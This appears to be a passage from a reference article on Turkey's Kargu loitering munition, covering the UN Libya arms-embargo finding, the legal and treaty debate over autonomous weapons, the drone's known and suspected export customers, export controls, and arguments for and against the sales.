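The Panel found that Turkey had breached the arms embargo by transferring the Kargu, a finding that does not depend on whether or how the drone attacked. Turkey's defence ministry has defended the country's military assistance as lawful help to a recognised government under a bilateral agreement. But the embargo makes no general exception for that government, and in 2022 the Panel found Libya in violation for procuring arms without advance approval from the Security Council's sanctions committee. According to Global Sanctions' *UN Panel of Experts presents annual Libya sanctions report* (2026), the Panel's latest report, which covers October 2024 to February 2026, again listed Turkey among the states in breach.

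The laws of war also apply whether or not a weapon is autonomous. Nasu writes that commanders and operators must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and must call off the attack if it turns out not to be. A commander could meet much of this duty in advance by sending the drone only where civilians are unlikely to be. Retreating troops pose a harder problem, because an army may attack soldiers who retreat but not soldiers who have surrendered or whose wounds have left them defenceless. Software that can label a shape "person" may be unable to detect that the person is unconscious. Nasu argues that a commander who knowingly uses a weapon with this defect may in effect be ordering that no quarter be given, which the law forbids.

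### The treaty debate

Nasu thinks that existing law already prohibits autonomous weapons that cannot comply with it, and that a treaty driven by fear would fail. The International Committee of the Red Cross, in an August 2021 statement that Rešlová reprints, asked states for new binding rules, including a ban on using autonomous weapons against people. That ban would cover a Kargu with an anti-personnel warhead that chose its own human targets, however careful its commander had been.

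Stop Killer Robots took the Libya report as proof that the technology had arrived and that states urgently needed to negotiate. UNIDIR concluded that if an autonomous drone looks just like any other, inspectors will struggle to enforce a rule that depends on autonomy. It urged states to study the case before they reviewed the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons that December. Bode and Watts later argued for binding rules without relying on the Libya claim. They hold that loitering munitions in general have already set problematic precedents for human control over the use of force.

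The United States and Russia have both resisted binding rules. *Meaningful Human Command* notes that there is still no universally accepted definition of an autonomous weapon. The drafters of any treaty would have to decide whether their definition covers a drone that loses its link and finishes an attack that a person began.

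## Who has bought the Kargu

Azerbaijan is the only foreign country that has publicly confirmed owning the Kargu. STM says it has exported the drone to more than 15 countries but has not named them. Other sources name a few more countries, usually with little evidence.

### Azerbaijan

Azerbaijan confirmed that it had the Kargu on 10 June 2024, when its defence ministry released a video of a soldier launching one at "Caucasian Eagle", an exercise for special forces from Azerbaijan, Georgia and Turkey. *Kargu loitering munition used in Azerbaijan exercise* (Binnie, 2024) reports that the buttons on the control unit had Azerbaijani labels, which suggests that the drone did not belong to the Turkish troops. The video implies that the Kargu destroyed a vehicle, but the footage jumps just before the explosion, which Binnie thought looked too large for the drone's small fragmentation warhead.

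Azerbaijan may have had the drone much earlier. In October 2020, during its war with Armenia over Nagorno-Karabakh, photographs circulated online of more than two dozen Kargus supposedly in Azerbaijani service. Nobody has confirmed where the photographs were taken. The often repeated figure of at least 27 Azerbaijani Kargus seems to come from Turkish press coverage that month, and is probably a count of the drones in the pictures. If so, it doesn't indicate the size of any order.

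Mitzer and Oliemans (2021), who track military equipment through photographs and videos, listed the Kargu among Azerbaijan's drones. They marked another munition on the list as "not yet seen", which suggests they thought someone had seen the Kargu. They also counted 74 ground targets that loitering munitions visibly destroyed in the 44-day war, but attributed none of them to the Kargu. Azerbaijan had several larger Israeli types that could account for all 74.

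The most specific claim about how Azerbaijan used the Kargu comes from *Media* (2022), a short item in which the Azerbaijani news agency Report relays a Turkish outlet. It says Azerbaijani forces turned to the drone when heavy fog made it too hard to see. This is possible, since a small drone can fly low and close to its target, but fog also hampers the Kargu's cameras. The item's only evidence is a photograph of a Kargu, which can't show how anyone used it. Azerbaijan probably had Kargus by the end of the war and may well have used some, but nobody has documented a particular strike.

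The 2020 photographs also predate STM's announcement of its first Kargu export contract by nine months. STM announced the contract in July 2021 and said it would complete the deliveries that year, according to Eurasia Diary's *Turkey does first exports of 'kamikaze drone' Kargu*. If the photographs are genuine, Turkey may have given Azerbaijan drones from its own stocks, or STM may have sold them without an announcement. Something similar seems to have happened with the Kargus in Libya, which the UN Panel listed as a breach of the arms embargo and which also arrived before STM's "first" export. A list of STM's announced customers, even if it named them all, might therefore omit some of the forces that have had the drone.

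### The buyers STM has not named

STM has announced at least four Kargu export contracts without naming a buyer. One came in 2021, and the next two, in May and June 2025, were for drones with the armour-piercing warhead. STM said both customers already used the anti-personnel version, so these sales added no new countries.

The fourth contract, in January 2026, was the Kargu's first in Europe. *STM secures first European export of Kargu and Alpagu loitering munitions* (Yaylali, Janes) describes the customer only as a European NATO country. STM said that the country also belongs to the EU, which leaves 23 candidates. One of them, Portugal, has ordered naval supply ships from STM, but that is hardly evidence that it bought drones. Nobody seems to have named the buyer since.

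Under this contract, STM will integrate the Kargu and the smaller Alpagu with the customer's armoured vehicles. It will also supply battle-management software, which armies use to share the positions of friendly and enemy units. Güleryüz hopes to extend the work to more types of vehicle once this project succeeds, so the first order may be modest. STM has not published the number of drones or the price. Army Recognition's headline, *Türkiye’s STM Delivers KARGU And ALPAGU Loitering Munitions To European NATO Country* (2026), is premature, because STM had announced only that the parties had signed the contract. There seems to be no later announcement of a delivery.

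### Peru, Japan and other possible buyers

Some online lists of Kargu users include Peru, which supposedly bought the drone through a local firm, Diseños Casanave. The firm does sell drones to the Peruvian armed forces. Saumeth Cadavid reported one such sale in *Diseños Casanave sells CW-40D reconnaissance drones to Peru*, but that drone is unarmed, and the firm makes it with a Chinese partner. Neither STM nor the Peruvian government appears to have confirmed a Kargu purchase.

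STM claimed Kargu buyers on three continents before it made its first European sale, so by that count at least one buyer must be outside Asia and Africa, in the Americas or Oceania. This gives the Peruvian story some support, but it would fit many other countries equally well.

Other reports describe interest or offers, but no sales. Shephard's *African militaries show interest in Kargu but Japan may remain elusive* quotes Güleryüz as saying in 2022 that STM was talking to 20 countries about the Kargu. It also reported Asian and African interest after an arms fair in South Africa. In September 2022, Turkey's foreign minister, Mevlüt Çavuşoğlu, said in Tokyo that Turkey was willing to sell drones to Japan, including the Kargu. There is no sign that Japan accepted.

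### Why nobody can check the total

STM's count of countries has grown, and it has become less clear what the count covers. The newest figure comes from *STM, Millî Savunma Teknolojileriyle Üç Kıtada Gücünü Sergiliyor* (2026), which reads like a company press release and appeared on the Turkish defence site Savunma Günlüğü.

| Date | Countries | Continents | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
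| May 2025 | More than 10 | 3 | The Kargu, variously "selected", "exported" and in "active use" |
| January 2026 | 15 | 4 | All of STM's tactical drones, "in service" |
| September 2026 | More than 15 | 4 | The Kargu alone, exported |

In January, the figure of 15 countries included customers for STM's other drones, such as the Togan scout. Eight months later, the Kargu alone supposedly had more than 15. STM often doesn't announce its buyers, so it may have found several new ones. But it seems more likely that someone applied the figure for the whole range to the Kargu, its best-known product.

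STM also counts countries that have signed a contract as users of the drone. In January it included its new European customer among the countries where its drones were "in service", although the project had barely begun. Journalists have made the count even less clear. Army Recognition's *Türkiye’s STM KARGU kamikaze drone with armour-piercing warhead secures second export contract* mentions "interest" from more than ten countries, whereas STM had claimed exports.

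A more useful count would separate these stages, as the conflict-research organisation Crisis Group did for Turkish drones of all makes in *Türkiye's Growing Drone Exports* (2023). It found 26 states that had the drones, seven awaiting delivery and eight that had expressed interest. If STM's figure for the Kargu mixed these groups in the same proportions, only about two-thirds of its "users" would have the drone.

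Independent data on the arms trade are little help in identifying the Kargu's buyers. SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute that keeps the main public database of arms transfers, covers only major weapons because public information is too poor to track the rest. Its minimum weight for drones is 150 kg, about twenty times the weight of a Kargu, but it classes one-way attack drones as missiles and exempts them from that limit, so the Kargu's weight alone may not exclude it. SIPRI would still need to know who had bought the drones and how many had arrived.

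SIPRI's totals don't show who bought the Kargu either. *Trends in International Arms Transfers, 2025* (George, Djokic and colleagues, 2026) ranks Turkey eleventh among the world's arms exporters for 2021–25, with 1.8% of the total, up 122% from the previous five years. Turkey's largest customers were Pakistan, the United Arab Emirates and Ukraine, but these figures cover all major arms, and a few hundred Kargus would add very little to them compared with a warship. George and colleagues also warn that secrecy makes arms transfers to conflicts hard to track, especially in Africa, where STM has been looking for customers.

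### Export rules

A 2004 law requires Turkish companies to get a permit from the defence ministry before exporting weapons. Exporters must normally also supply an end-user certificate, in which the buyer states who will use the weapons and promises not to pass them on without permission. Turkey does not publish individual permits, so outsiders cannot tell whether any permit for the Kargu limits how the buyer may use it. The state also has a commercial interest in whether STM gets a permit, because its procurement agency owns most of the company.

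International missile rules hardly affect the Kargu. The Missile Technology Control Regime is an informal agreement among 35 states, including Turkey, to limit exports of missiles and drones. Its strictest controls apply to systems that can carry at least 500 kg over at least 300 km. Looser controls apply to most other systems that can fly 300 km, whatever they carry. The founding members chose these thresholds in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons, rather than small drones like the Kargu, which has a 1.4 kg warhead.

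The regime measures range by how far a drone can fly one way, ignoring the limits of its radio link. By that measure the Kargu's range is about 36 km rather than 10 km, still less than an eighth of the threshold. STM's newer Kuzgun, a one-way attack drone with a range of more than 1,000 km, is well above it. SIPRI calls the regime a cornerstone of missile control but says that changes in technology, among other problems, are straining it. Lowering the range threshold enough to cover the Kargu would also cover many ordinary battlefield weapons, so national licensing is likely to remain the main control.

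### What the buyers get

It is unclear whether foreign customers receive the swarm software. In May 2025 STM wrote that the Kargu is "integrated with technologies allowing it to operate in swarm configurations", but a particular customer may have bought it without the software. No public document seems to show that any foreign army has received the software.

No public document seems to show that the exported version requires human approval before a strike. In its January 2026 announcement, STM did not say whether the contract obliges the buyer to follow its man-in-the-loop principle or whether the software enforces it. The Azerbaijani labels show that STM adapts at least the control unit for its customers, so different armies may have different versions.

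The European contract raises a further problem because, once the Kargu is connected to battle-management software, its operator could receive targets from another vehicle or a distant observer. The operator might then approve a symbol on a map without looking at the target through the drone's camera. STM also promises to fit the system to the customer's "doctrines", which could make human control either stricter or looser.

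Customers may eventually be able to change the software themselves. Turkish industry representatives and analysts told Crisis Group that Turkish exporters share more know-how than their rivals, including about drones' operating systems. In Breaking Defense's *Turkey’s STM debuts new unmanned systems, is ‘really open’ to Gulf collaboration* (2026), Güleryüz says that STM has signed preliminary agreements in the Middle East and could produce its drones in Gulf countries, though he does not mention the Kargu. Engineers who build a drone under licence are more likely than soldiers who receive a finished one to learn how to remove a restriction.

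### The case for the sales

Exports bring Turkey money and influence. *Unpacking the Debate on Turkish Drones* (2022), by the Turkish think tank SETA, argues that drones strengthen the country's deterrence and bargaining power and help it build military partnerships. Some Turkish officials told Crisis Group that drones can also reduce the risk of escalation, at least in the short run, by helping weaker states deter stronger ones.

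Buyers of Turkish drones tend to praise speed and price. A senior Malian officer told AFP that Turkey offered "a speed we don't have elsewhere, not even in Russia or China", according to Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey's drone industry fuels African conflicts*. Crisis Group puts the price of a Bayraktar TB2 at about $5 million, compared with an estimated $20 million for the American MQ-9 Reaper. The Kargu may be similarly good value, but this is hard to check because STM has not published its export contract prices.

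European armies also need loitering munitions faster than European factories can make them. Army Recognition's analyst, Teoman Nicanci, says this is the main reason the January contract is attractive, but adds that the contract makes the customer more dependent on a non-EU supplier for hardware and critical software. Shephard's *October drone digest* forecasts that annual world spending on loitering munitions will rise nearly fifty-fold between 2020 and 2029.

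### The case against

Crisis Group warns that buyers may use Turkish drones unlawfully or take too little care to protect civilians. In 2022 international media reported that Ethiopian forces had used them against civilians in the war in Tigray, which both Ethiopia and Turkey denied. A Turkish official told Crisis Group that Turkey briefly suspended exports to Ethiopia after US criticism. But when Russia complained about Ukraine's use of Turkish drones, Ankara suggested that it was not responsible for what its customers did with them. That position makes STM's assurances that a person controls every Kargu strike less reassuring, because that person may belong to a foreign army.

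Robert Menendez, then a US senator, called Turkey's drone sales "dangerous, destabilizing and a threat to peace and human rights", ProPublica reported in an article about the TB2.

The TB2 is an imperfect guide to the risks of the Kargu. It needs a runway, a trained crew and a steady supply of Turkish ammunition and parts, all of which give Turkey some leverage over the customer. The Kargu needs much less support, and an army can store it in a warehouse for years. Suspending exports would stop further shipments but would not disable drones already delivered, unless STM has built in an undisclosed lock. Small munitions are also easier to steal or pass to a militia. However, each Kargu can carry out only one strike, so a customer at war would soon need more, and its short range and small warhead limit the harm each one can do.

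The dispute over Libya has also become part of the debate on exports. The OECD's *Export of Turkish AI-Enabled Armed Drones to NATO/EU Country Raises Risk Concerns*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, classes the European sale as a hazard because the drones have "autonomous targeting and lethal capabilities". An AI system wrote that assessment, and the OECD does not present it as its official view. The assessment also assumes that the drones can choose targets themselves, which is disputed. The concern about buyers would remain even if they could not, since a soldier who picks the wrong target by hand can also kill civilians.
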